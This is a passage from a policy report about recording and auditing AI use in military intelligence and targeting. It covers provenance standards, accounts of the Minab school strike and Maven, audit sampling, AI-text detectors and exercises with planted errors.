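wasAssociatedWith(translate, translator)
```

The top four lines name the items and the bottom four link them. The whole chain is easier to read as a table:

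| Time | Activity | Used | Produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Detect | Drone footage | Flagged vessel | Ship detector 4.2 |
| 09:05 | Check | Drone footage, flagged vessel | Identification | Imagery analyst |
| 09:10 | Translate | Radio message | English text | Translator 2.3 |
| 09:12 | Summarise | Identification, English text | Draft | Language model 7.1 |
| 09:20 | Edit and sign | Draft | Report, without the word "possible" | Intelligence officer |
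| 09:24 | Rank | Report | Three ranked options | Planning tool 3.0 |
| 09:30 | Brief | Report, top option | Briefing | Staff officer |

The editing software keeps both the draft and the signed report, so anyone who compares them can see that the officer removed "possible". Maven's users could also have used the version numbers to see which model wrote a summary after the Pentagon replaced Claude.

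PROV has a category for software agents but none for AI, because it is a general-purpose standard. An armed force would have to add its own attribute to distinguish the translator from a spreadsheet. Records can also be wrong, so PROV includes what W3C calls a bundle, which lets people record where a provenance record itself came from. An ally's record could arrive in a bundle that shows which service compiled it and when.

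### A notice for the commander and a full record for the staff

The commander doesn't need the whole table. Software could derive a short notice from it in four steps:

1. Start at the briefing and follow the links back to the original material, which here is the drone footage and the radio message.
2. For each original, list the agents that used it directly. The ship detector and the analyst used the footage, but only the translator used the radio message.
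3. Select the originals that no person used.
4. Put them into a standard sentence: "Software translated the radio message. No record that a person heard it."

This automatically counts the sources whose originals no person examined. The wording "no record" matters because a linguist in the room may have listened to the original without the software registering it.

The notice leaves out three of the four AI steps to stay short. It may need a second line about the planning tool, because the record shows that the tool produced three options and the briefing used only one. That line could be "Two other options available," which the commander could read in a second.

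Staff would see the full table and could open each item. If a staff member asks a linguist to listen to the message, the linguist's check adds a row, step 3 no longer selects the message, and the notice disappears.

The same tracing can catch false corroboration. Suppose the briefing cites "our imagery" and an ally's report, and the software traces both to the same flag from the detector. The screen can then show the commander that they are one piece of evidence. If the two reports lead to different photographs, the screen can show that too, but it can't show how strongly the detector's errors are correlated.

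Staff can also trace an error forwards. If testers discover that translator 2.3 misreads the fishermen's dialect, software can list every report that used its output. Such a list would have helped the American agencies that warned in 2002 that a source was a fabricator but left his reports in circulation.

A record can even reveal some of what a screen never shows. If the detector's entry lists all 1,000 images it searched, software can count the 950 that no person opened, though not any launchers in them.

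*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) offers a screen design that is close to the missile-boat case. The team works for the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. In their scenario, a submarine's periscope picks up three vessels. Software labels two as civilian but can't classify the third, so it draws a red box around that vessel and warns the officer. The screen shows the confidence for each label and the risk of either choice, whether an attack on the submarine or harm to civilians.

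When the officer clicks to analyse the vessel, a heatmap marks the parts of the image that led to each label, with the bow accounting for the military one. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision. To show that this is technically realistic, the researchers ran a classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. It gave 28 percent to "training ship", which they count as civilian, and 20 percent to "patrol boat".

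This is a good warning because it raises one question that the officer can answer by looking. But it helps only the officer at the periscope. If that officer reports "fishing boat" to a headquarters, the commander won't see the scores or the harpoon unless a record travels with the report. The screens are also mock-ups, and the paper reports no trial with officers.

Anneken and colleagues want the software to require and log a click after each step, so reviewers can later tell what the officer had seen. In another of their scenarios, a red overlay blinks until an officer guarding a camp clicks on it. People will click just to stop the blinking, so the log is weak evidence that they understood the warning. How long someone had an item open would be slightly better evidence, because a linguist who played three seconds of a forty-second message can't have heard all of it.

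### What Cursor on Target already carries

Some military messages have carried information about their origin for two decades. Cursor on Target is a simple format that military systems use to exchange information about what is where, and when. Mike Butler of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, conceived it in June 2002. By fiscal year 2014, more than 300 systems used it, according to MITRE's *After Action Report* on a meeting of the format's users.

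Each Cursor-on-Target message has a field named "how". Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues (2009), in *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User's Guide*, define it as a hint about how the coordinates were generated. Values beginning with "h" mean a person entered the position, and values beginning with "m" mean a machine generated it. For example, "m-g" marks a position from GPS. The *CoT Domain Model*, a description of the format's fields, explains that the hint shows what types of error to expect and helps software weight the data when it combines several inputs. Telling a commander that AI contributed to a recommendation serves much the same purpose, because it helps the commander anticipate errors and decide how much weight to give the recommendation.

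But the field covers only the coordinates. If the drone works out the missile boat's position by GPS, the field is set to "m" even if an experienced sailor identified the boat. If an analyst marks the boat on a map by hand, it is set to "h" even if a model identified the boat. And because GPS isn't AI, "m" doesn't show that AI was involved. Developers may also forget the field. The guide by Kristan and colleagues lists it as one of 12 required fields, but their sample of a compliant message lacks it.

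Other parts of the format come closer to a provenance record:

| Part of the message | What it records | What is missing for the missile boat |
|---|---|---|
| Type | What the object is, such as a hostile surface vessel | Who or what identified it, and how confidently |
| Position error | How far off the position may be, in metres | Any error in the identification |
| Flow tags | Each system that handled the message, and when | What each system did to it |
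| Links | Related objects, such as the sensor behind a sighting | A standard way to name a model and its version |

A commander's map could therefore show that the position is accurate to about 45 metres without showing that the detector assigned only 71 percent confidence to the label "missile boat". A cautious sender can choose the type "suspect" instead of "hostile", but this is a rather coarse way to express doubt.

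The designers of Cursor on Target left out confidence on purpose. *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target* (Butler, 2005) explains why, using the example of a tree outside Butler's office. Butler is 100 percent certain that it is a plant, 90 percent certain that it is an oak and 70 percent certain that it is a red oak, so a single figure would mislead. He planned to put confidence in an optional extension if anyone needed it, and in 2005 nobody had. A single figure would also mislead in the case of the missile boat, because the detector's confidence may be very high that the object is a boat and much lower that the boat carries missiles, and its output contains no information about the crew's intentions.

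Butler also left out who sent the message. In his experience, people who wanted to know this were trying to infer something else. They would assume, for instance, that a special forces unit had a laser designator, so he preferred a field showing whether the unit had a working one. By the same reasoning, "no linguist has heard this" is more useful to a commander than "translator 2.3". That is a good reason to leave the model's name out of a short notice, but the name should still be kept, because staff need it to find reports that share a source, or to recall them when a model turns out to be faulty.

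The format can lose history too. According to the *CoT Domain Model*, the latest message about an object overwrites the earlier ones, so an analyst's confirmation can replace the detector's flag unless a system keeps both. Routers can also modify messages before forwarding them.

An armed force could put AI provenance in the optional part of the message, but it should probably keep the addition small. Butler estimated that a good developer could implement the basic format in about 12 hours, whereas the specification of Link 16, an older military data standard, ran to 7,000 pages and nobody had fully implemented it in 20 years. A link to a full record stored elsewhere would be easier to adopt than copying the record into every message.

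### Attaching the record to the report

If the record is stored separately from the report, someone has to check that it still matches the report the commander is reading. Cryptographic software can make this possible by calculating a short code from the report and its record, then signing the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed a word in either the report or the record.

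NATO has a standard for tying descriptive data to the information it describes. *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) is meant to keep that link consistent throughout the information's life and across organisations. *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, an entry in NATO's catalogue of security products, describes German software that creates and verifies labels with a strong cryptographic link to classified data.

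These are security labels, which control who may read a document and don't show who or what wrote it. Isode (2026), a software vendor, reports that NATO is moving to make its standard for them mandatory. Isode also mentions interoperability tests at CWIX, a NATO exercise, in 2025, but those concerned security labels rather than AI provenance. But NATO describes the binding standard as generally applicable, so in principle it could attach a PROV record to a report the same way it attaches a "secret" label.

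Civilian companies have a more developed system called Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential is a signed record of a file's origin and changes, and C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) has a section on attaching credentials to AI-generated content. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US NSA wrote with Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, discusses a "durable" version that adds a digital watermark to the file and a way to match the file by its fingerprint. These let people find the credential again if it gets separated from the file.

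A valid signature is easy to mistake for a guarantee. C2PA (2025) makes clear that credentials don't judge whether the provenance data are true. If the analyst had signed the report on the Chinese ship with such a credential, a commander could have learned the following:

| Question | Would a valid credential answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the report since the analyst signed it? | Yes |
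| Whose key signed it? | Yes |
| What did the analyst declare about AI? | Yes |
| Did the analyst declare every use of AI? | No |
| Was the cargo nuclear? | No |

The credential would have protected the false finding from tampering, and might have made the report look more trustworthy, as the standard format did. A signature helps most against forgery, or against someone who quietly deletes a caveat further up the chain. An analyst would also find it hard to deny having signed a statement that no AI was used, which is a reason not to sign a false one.

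### Where the record has gaps

An analyst can most easily break the record of origin by retyping a chatbot's answer, because the software records only a person typing. An editor that logs pasted text would help when an analyst forgets to disclose the source, since a reviewer could see that 400 characters came from elsewhere, but it wouldn't detect retyping. Digital fingerprints can help people recognise a picture that has lost its credential, but there is little to match once an analyst has put a chatbot's answer in their own words.

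Tools outside the system can make the record wrong even when everyone is honest. Suppose a commercial supplier uses AI to count vehicles in satellite images and delivers a table of numbers. The military's record lists the table as an original, with no earlier history. Under the four-step rule, an analyst who opens the table counts as having examined the original, although nobody has looked at the images. Contracts could require suppliers to deliver their own records. Until they do, the software should mark such material as "earlier history unknown" and include that label in the notice.

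Records may also be lost when a report passes between classification levels or allies. A record that names a satellite or an agent can be more sensitive than the report it describes, so a security officer may have to remove it. Technical limits can also lead to records being removed. Kristan and colleagues describe the optional part of a Cursor on Target message as a natural place to filter out details for access, security or bandwidth, and any AI provenance would be in that part.

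An army could pass on meaningless identifiers instead of the full record. If our imagery report and the ally's report both list item 7f3a among their origins, the commander knows they share an origin without learning what it is. This fails if an ally assigns new identifiers, and some services may consider even the overlap too revealing.

A new signature can hide a missing record. C2PA accepts that provenance may be incomplete and suggests that people can still trust a file based on who signed it most recently. That may be enough for a newspaper photograph, but in the strait, the most recent signer would be an officer who wrongly believed that a linguist had translated the message.

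Even a complete record doesn't show how much each step matters, since the translation and the summary get one row each. To find out, staff could have the software repeat its part without the radio message. The language model would write a new draft from the identification alone, and the planning tool would rank the options again. If "attack" still came first, the translation would matter less. This version of the counterfactual test takes little effort, but it leaves out the officer's edits and the staff officer's judgement.

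Each added source greatly increases the number of times staff would have to repeat the work, because they would have to remove sources in combination as well as one at a time. Two sources require three runs (without the first, without the second and without both), and ten require 1,023. Staff would probably test only the few sources that no person has examined and ask the planner about the rest.

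Finally, a commander may have only seconds to decide. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, the 12-word notice takes three seconds to read and the full table closer to half a minute. A linguist couldn't check the message in that time, so the record is more useful if software acts on it before the commander sees anything. In the example, the translator finished at 09:11 and the briefing began at 09:30. Software could have put the recording at the top of the linguist's queue as soon as the message appeared in a report that might lead to an attack. The commander would then have seen the notice only if the linguist hadn't checked the recording in time.

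## Audits that find undisclosed or misdescribed AI use

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. More than nine months later, the public still doesn't know exactly what part AI played.

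A complete record of origin might have settled the question within days. Without one, an auditor who took no part in the work has to reconstruct the record afterwards. Audits can also uncover AI use that no commander suspected.

### The competing accounts of Minab

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

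Within two weeks, on 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether AI, "including the use of the Maven Smart System", had helped identify the school as a target. The question was reasonable but rather narrow, because the Pentagon could truthfully answer no even if software had moved the building up a list of targets, or if staff had relied on software to check the list.

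The press has since published several accounts. Albergotti (2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on investigators' findings. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, Bloomberg's September investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials and quotes Palantir.

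| Account | What went wrong | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's sources | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and left the school on a target list that people maintain | Not to blame |
| Los Angeles Times, via The Decoder | An analyst noted the changes in 2019, in a tool with no link to the target database | Not established |
| Bloomberg's sources | Old intelligence, rushed planning and cuts to civilian-protection staff | Some staff trusted Maven too much |
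| Palantir | Not stated | No evidence that its software was at fault |
| Pentagon investigation | Not public | Not public |

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because Albergotti's sources explain how the building got onto the list and Bloomberg's explain why nobody took it off. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven didn't do this routinely in February.

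If that is right, staff at Central Command apparently relied in the Minab case on a check that no machine had done, which is almost the reverse of the missile-boat case, where the commander in the strait doesn't know that a machine did some of the work. The label "AI-assisted" on the Minab target file could have made this worse by suggesting that AI had looked for problems. An audit therefore has to look for misdescribed AI use as well as undisclosed use.

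AI might even have prevented the strike on the school. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented it. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images. It isn't publicly known whether they did. The Decoder adds that American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is also unclear whether anyone started that process.

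The official findings could answer some of this, but they remain secret. The United States opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found it at fault, and planned to interview everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026, citing an unnamed official). In October, Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly complete for several months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The report does not seem to have been released by early December, after the elections.

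### Records that would settle the question

Most of the open questions about Minab are about ordinary events that a computer system could have logged.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who classified the site as military, and who last reviewed it? | The database entry and its edit history |
| Did Maven propose the building or raise its priority? | Maven's log of recommendations and rankings |
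| Which images did reviewers open, and how old were they? | Viewing logs |
| Did anyone request vetting or a computer comparison of images? | The requests and their results |
| What did staff think Maven had checked? | Training material, messages and interviews |
| What did the approving commander see? | A saved copy of the briefing or screen |

What staff believed is the hardest question to answer, because software logs don't record it. Investigators have to ask people, preferably soon and before they read about the case in the news.

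A headquarters must also keep the logs until someone asks for them. If it deletes its chatbot logs after 30 days and an investigation opens after 60, the investigators have only people's memories to rely on. In October, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on how the administration retains AI-related documents, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026).

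### Tracing one decision back through the logs

After a disaster or a near miss, auditors can work backwards from the decision:

1. They stop any routine deletion of logs and save the versions of the models in use.
2. They obtain the recommendation exactly as the decision-maker received it.
3. They ask each person involved, separately, which steps AI performed and what it checked.
4. They follow each finding through the logs to the original image, recording or document.
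5. They compare the logs with the answers and note every difference.
6. They find out whether each difference could have changed the decision.

Auditors should interview the staff before showing them the logs, since people may adjust their memories to fit what the logs show. In the strait, the intelligence officer might say that a linguist translated the radio message, but the log would show that software did. At Central Command, a planner might say that Maven had checked the age of the intelligence, but the log would show no such check.

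A trace can be very thorough, but it begins only after somebody suspects that something is wrong. The Chinese ship report came under scrutiny shortly before armed personnel were due to board. If a chatbot's false finding leads only to a wasted patrol, probably nobody will investigate it. Traces are also a poor guide to how common a practice is, because investigators choose cases that went badly. If they find undisclosed chatbot use in four out of five failures, chatbot use might be a frequent cause of failure, or it might be just as common in reports that turned out well.

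### Sampling finished products

Auditors can estimate how common hidden AI use is by checking products that nobody has complained about. They draw a random sample from a complete list of the products a unit issued over, say, three months. The unit doesn't choose the sample because it may offer its best work. For each product, the auditors record what was disclosed about AI and compare this with the logs of the tools its authors used while working on it. If the two don't match, the auditors ask the authors why, since the mismatch may be a serious omission or the authors may have used a chatbot for something unrelated.

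The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose 2 percent of products involve hidden AI use. The chance that *n* randomly chosen products include none of these is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden use, the auditors need 0.98ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 149 products. If the check catches only half of the hidden uses, each product has a 1 percent chance of revealing one, and the auditors need 299.

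| Share of products that hide AI use | Products to check if the check catches every case | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Dividing 3 by the share of products in which the check would reveal hidden AI use gives the approximate sample size. These numbers apply only when the unit issues many more products than the auditors check. If a unit issued only 200 products, four of which hid AI use, the auditors would need to check 105.

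At half an hour per product, one auditor can check 149 products in about two weeks, which is manageable for a large headquarters. Very rare cases take much more work to find, so auditors should probably sample more heavily from products that led to an attack or a boarding than from weekly summaries.

Finding nothing is also informative if the auditors know how much hidden AI use their check catches. After 149 clean results from a perfect check, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 2 percent of products hide AI use. If the check misses half the cases, the limit is about 4 percent. To measure what the check misses, they could ask a few analysts to write test products with undisclosed chatbot findings, mix these into the sample, and count how many the other auditors catch.

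The check will still miss some cases, such as answers an analyst retyped from a chatbot on a private phone. Sampling works best against forgetfulness, unclear forms and software that doesn't show its own AI, and worst against people determined to hide their AI use.

### Why AI-text detectors are weak evidence

Auditors who rely on a detector instead of the logs can wrongly flag many reports. A detector is a program that estimates from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. Suppose AI wrote 100 of a unit's 1,000 reports, and the detector flags 90 percent of the AI-written reports and 5 percent of the others. It would flag 90 AI-written reports and 45 others, so a third of the flagged reports would be flagged wrongly.

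| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Written by a person | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 45 are wrong, or one in three. If AI wrote only 2 percent of the reports, the same detector would correctly flag 18 reports and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong. A commander who disciplined analysts on this evidence would punish many innocent people. The false-alarm rate could be higher for military reports, since they follow fixed formats and use stock phrases.

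Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss the far more dangerous case, in which an author puts a chatbot's unchecked finding into their own words. It would also flag a report whose author had verified everything and then used AI to tidy the prose.

A detector could still help auditors decide where to look. In the example with 100 AI-written reports, checking only flagged reports would raise the share of AI-written reports among those checked from 10 percent to 67 percent. Auditors would still need to confirm each case from the logs and check a random sample to estimate how common AI use was across the unit.

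### Rerunning an assessment without the AI output

Logs can show that software translated a message, but not whether the translation changed the recommendation. Auditors can test this by having people repeat the assessment without the translation. For the missile boat, they would rebuild the file as it stood that morning and make a second version without the translated message. They would assign the versions at random to teams of planners who didn't know the case, and compare how often teams with each version recommended an attack. A third version, with a linguist's translation, would show whether the machine translation led to different recommendations than a human one.

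Each copy needs more than one team, because planners can disagree even about identical files. Even twenty teams, which few headquarters can spare to investigate one radio message, may not settle the question. Suppose eight of the ten teams that receive the translation recommend an attack, while only three of the ten teams without it do. If the translation made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7 percent of the time.

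Building the comparison into routine work would take less effort. A headquarters could withhold an AI output from some randomly chosen low-stakes assessments, much as Ben-Michael and colleagues withheld a formula's scores from judges in randomly chosen cases. After a few months, its staff would know how often the output changed the result on average, but not whether it had done so in the strait.

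Auditors who want to rerun the software need the old version. Claude supplied some of Maven's language features in February but was gone by October, so nobody can reproduce its output on the current platform. Even the right version may not reproduce what an officer saw, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Saving the original output is therefore more important than saving the model.

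Minab would require a different test, because the absence of a warning may have misled staff there. Auditors could give planners a similar target file, with the location disguised, and add one line to half of the copies: "No software has checked whether this entry is current." They would then count how many planners in each group asked for a newer image. A big difference between the groups would support the claim that people had trusted a check that didn't exist.

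### Exercises with planted errors

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions involving AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An exercise can measure how often human approval stops an error.

The organisers collect mistakes that the unit's software makes or could plausibly make, such as a mistranslated idiom or a fishing boat labelled as a warship, and plant them among correct outputs in the exercise material. The staff work at their normal pace without knowing where the errors are. Observers record who notices each error, how long it takes, and whether the warning reaches the commander. Whether it reaches the commander matters because an analyst can spot a mistake and write a careful note that nobody else reads, as apparently happened with the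 2019 note about Minab.

The organisers need the correct outputs to identify staff who distrust everything. A team that rejects every translation will reject all the wrong ones, but it will also throw away good intelligence. The organisers can also put specific labels on half of the material and leave the rest unlabelled, to test whether disclosure helps people find errors. Existing experiments with soldiers have hardly addressed this question.

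Central Command could have tested its staff's trust in Maven this way before the war. The organisers would have entered into Maven a former military site that was now a school, then checked whether the software flagged it or any user objected. If neither had happened, the staff would have learned that Maven didn't perform the check they expected.

The results would still be rough. If a team notices 12 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. People also tend to be more alert when they know they are being tested, so the rate in a real war may be lower. The organisers must also remove every planted error afterwards, because a fictional launcher left in a database could become a real target nomination years later.

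### Who can carry out an audit

Inspectors general, the official watchdogs inside government departments, are probably in the best position to audit for hidden AI use, and their staff can have access to secret records. The Pentagon's inspector general already examines related work, and a letter from Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cites a May 2026 evaluation of the department's plan to reduce civilian harm. However, the independence of inspectors general is in some doubt. Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reported that lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's actions to have a chilling effect on watchdog offices and whistleblowers. Audits of hidden AI use need whistleblowers as well as watchdog offices, since the public learned of the Chinese ship incident from four anonymous sources.

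In September 2026 the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate that incident and Minab. They wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and demanded unrestricted access for the investigators (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). They also asked whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had occurred without becoming public. This was probably their most useful request, because answering it means looking beyond two famous cases, which sampling could help investigators do.

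The senators set an impossible standard when they wrote that good practice should ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Human analysts can't promise error-free reports either. A maximum rate for unverified AI findings would be more realistic, and auditors could measure it.

Neither a reply to the letter nor a resulting inspector general's review seems to have become public by early December. The three senators were in the minority when they wrote, so they couldn't subpoena the records by themselves. Congress as a whole has more power. The House committee's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. But under the House wording, the 30 days don't begin as long as the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is continuing.

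Congress also has its own auditor, the GAO. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations in the GAO's review of responsible AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But the GAO can only publicise problems, not make the Pentagon fix them, so it also had to ask Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two earlier recommendations that were still open.

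### What outside researchers can find: Maven in Somalia

Outside researchers don't need the Pentagon's permission, but they usually can't see its records. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, ran into this limit when it studied the arrival of Maven's image recognition in Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, dates the arrival to December 2017, based on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson. The study compares the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for strikes and deaths, and the last row is calculated from them.

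| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher death rate per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven could have contributed to both the increase in strikes and the higher death rate, since its purposes included finding more targets and attacking them faster.

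But the figures can't show that it did. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes. Either change could have increased strikes and deaths without any AI. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is fair, but the same data can't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more.

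A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. That would require a list of the strikes that used it, which is classified.

Shabibi also describes a case in which AI involvement was not public at the time. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. Maven's role became public almost seven years after the raid, in Manson's 2026 book.

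It isn't publicly known whether the commander, or the officials who rejected Barakat's claim, knew that software had found the vehicle. The software may well have detected a vehicle correctly. The important question for a reviewer would have been why anyone believed the people in it were enemies, and knowing that software had detected it would have been a good reason to ask.

### Secrecy and supplier confidentiality

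Such questions are hard to answer because the AI is opaque and the system around it is classified, a combination Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". An outside expert on image recognition might understand Maven's errors but have no clearance to see them, and an overseer with clearance might be unable to judge the model even after reading every file.

Her argument is strongest when an auditor has to explain why a model made an error. Checking whether anyone used the model requires only logs, so an inspector general's office with no AI experts could do it. Secrecy is therefore usually the greater obstacle to finding hidden AI involvement.

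Suppliers can also make an audit harder, because a company may hold the version history, the test results or some of the logs and regard them as trade secrets. In March 2026, Warner and five other senators asked six AI companies about the rules for the Defense Department's use of their technology and about their internal controls against misuse, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Voluntary answers are useful, but a contract giving government auditors access to the records would be much more dependable.

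People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government remains responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users' expectations can come to differ from a system's formal role. Auditors therefore also need the contracts, because they can detect this difference only by comparing what the contract requires of the software with what the staff believe it does. Before Minab, that comparison might have revealed a missing check in time to assign it to someone.

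An inspector general could keep the reports, targets and models classified and still publish some audit results, for example that 6 of 299 sampled products contained an AI finding that was not disclosed as such.
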